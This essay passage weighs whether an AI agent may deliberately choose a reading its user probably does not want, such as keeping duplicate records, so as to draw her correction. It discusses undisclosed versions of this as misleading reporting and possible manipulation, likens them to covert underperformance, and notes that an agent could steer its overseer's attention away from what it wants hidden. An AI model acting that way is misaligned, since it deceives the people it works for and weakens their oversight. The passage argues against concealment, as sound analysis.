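Suppose the assistant keeps the duplicates, tells the manager that the records are clean and waits for her to object. It has acted against its own view of what she wants. It has also pursued a subgoal she never agreed to, getting her to respond, which breaks OpenAI's principle on scope. Its report is misleading too. If the assistant says only that it corrected the postcodes, it hasn't lied, but it has left out the assumption she most needs to know about.

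Manipulation is harder to establish. OpenAI commits to keeping humanity in control of how people use AI, and to not letting anyone use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. It probably had more serious things in mind than a cluttered customer list. But the assistant is causing an annoyance to get a reaction and hiding that it is doing so. If it did this with millions of users, manipulation would be much easier to establish.

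The answer changes if the assistant discloses what it is doing. Suppose it reports that it corrected the postcodes and left 300 possible duplicates in place. It says that it thinks the manager probably wants them deleted but that some may be different people, and it asks whether to delete them. It has stated its assumption, taken a course she can reverse and left the decision to her. None of these rules seems to forbid that, and in practice it is almost the same as doing the uncontroversial part of the work and then asking a clarifying question.

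A model might still struggle to work out for itself whether it may choose a reading because of the response it will draw. To decide, it would need to apply rules like those on minimising assumptions about the user, showing caution and preferring human control, which were among the rules that produced the most disagreement in the experiment with five judges. A developer that wants a consistent answer should write a specific rule.

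### Why an agent has to announce the deviation

If an AI model has doubts about a project and quietly does worse work on it than it could, its developer may never find out, because deliberately poor work can look like an honest failure.

Unlike that model, an agent that chooses an eliciting reading does so in order to be corrected, and the reading is useful only if somebody notices it. Most of the testers approved a plainly dangerous command that they were shown, so an agent cannot count on its overseer to find a reading she did not want and has to tell her about it.

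An undisclosed eliciting reading would also be hard to tell apart from covert underperformance, because in both cases the agent does something other than what it believes its overseer wants without saying so. If a developer allowed this for a good purpose, any agent it caught underperforming could claim the same purpose. The model with doubts could have refused the project openly, so the objection is largely that it hid what it was doing. A similar objection applies to the judge who hides her reason for ruling against the hop growers.

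### The case for limited use and the case against

An eliciting reading is easiest to justify when the agent can undo the action, it reports clearly what it did and why, and an overseer can correct it with a word or a click. Agents can undo many of their actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible.

Even if the assistant clearly reports what it did, it may still have reason to depart from its best guess. A report makes either mistake visible only to someone who reads it, and people who click through permission prompts may not. If the manager ignores the assistant's message, she will still see the duplicates the next time she opens the list, but a customer whom the assistant wrongly archived will be missing, with nothing on the list to show it. On this argument, the assistant reports what it did to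 be honest, and leaves the duplicates in place so that the manager can notice the problem even if she doesn't read the report.

The same inattention also counts against the practice. Keeping the duplicates leads to far more corrections than deleting them. Each correction takes some of the manager's attention, and the testers' attention declined as the prompts accumulated. If frequent provocations reduced the share of mistakes the manager corrected from 80 per cent to about half, the eliciting reading would lose its entire advantage.

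She might also stop listening. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. People who grow tired of requests for a decision may stop the agent from asking rather than give it better instructions, and so lose a check on more serious mistakes.

A further objection is that the agent would be steering its overseer, since by choosing which of its possible mistakes she sees, it influences which questions she spends her time on. A manager who spends the morning sorting out duplicates is not looking at how the assistant handled refunds. An agent with aims of its own could use the same method to keep her from examining something it wanted to hide, and she could not tell from any single case whether it was doing so.

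The manager could lose trust in the assistant even if every such reading were harmless. Once she learns that it kept the duplicates while expecting her to want them deleted, she will have to wonder, whenever it does something odd, whether it misunderstood her or is trying to get her to respond. She relies on its mistakes to show her where her instructions were unclear, and deliberate mistakes make that harder to see.

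These objections are much weaker if the manager chooses the arrangement herself. She might tell the assistant to leave anything doubtful in place because she would rather sort it out later. She knows why the duplicates are there, decides how much clutter she can tolerate and can change her mind at any time. But then the assistant is following her instructions, and keeping the duplicates is its best guess about what she wants.
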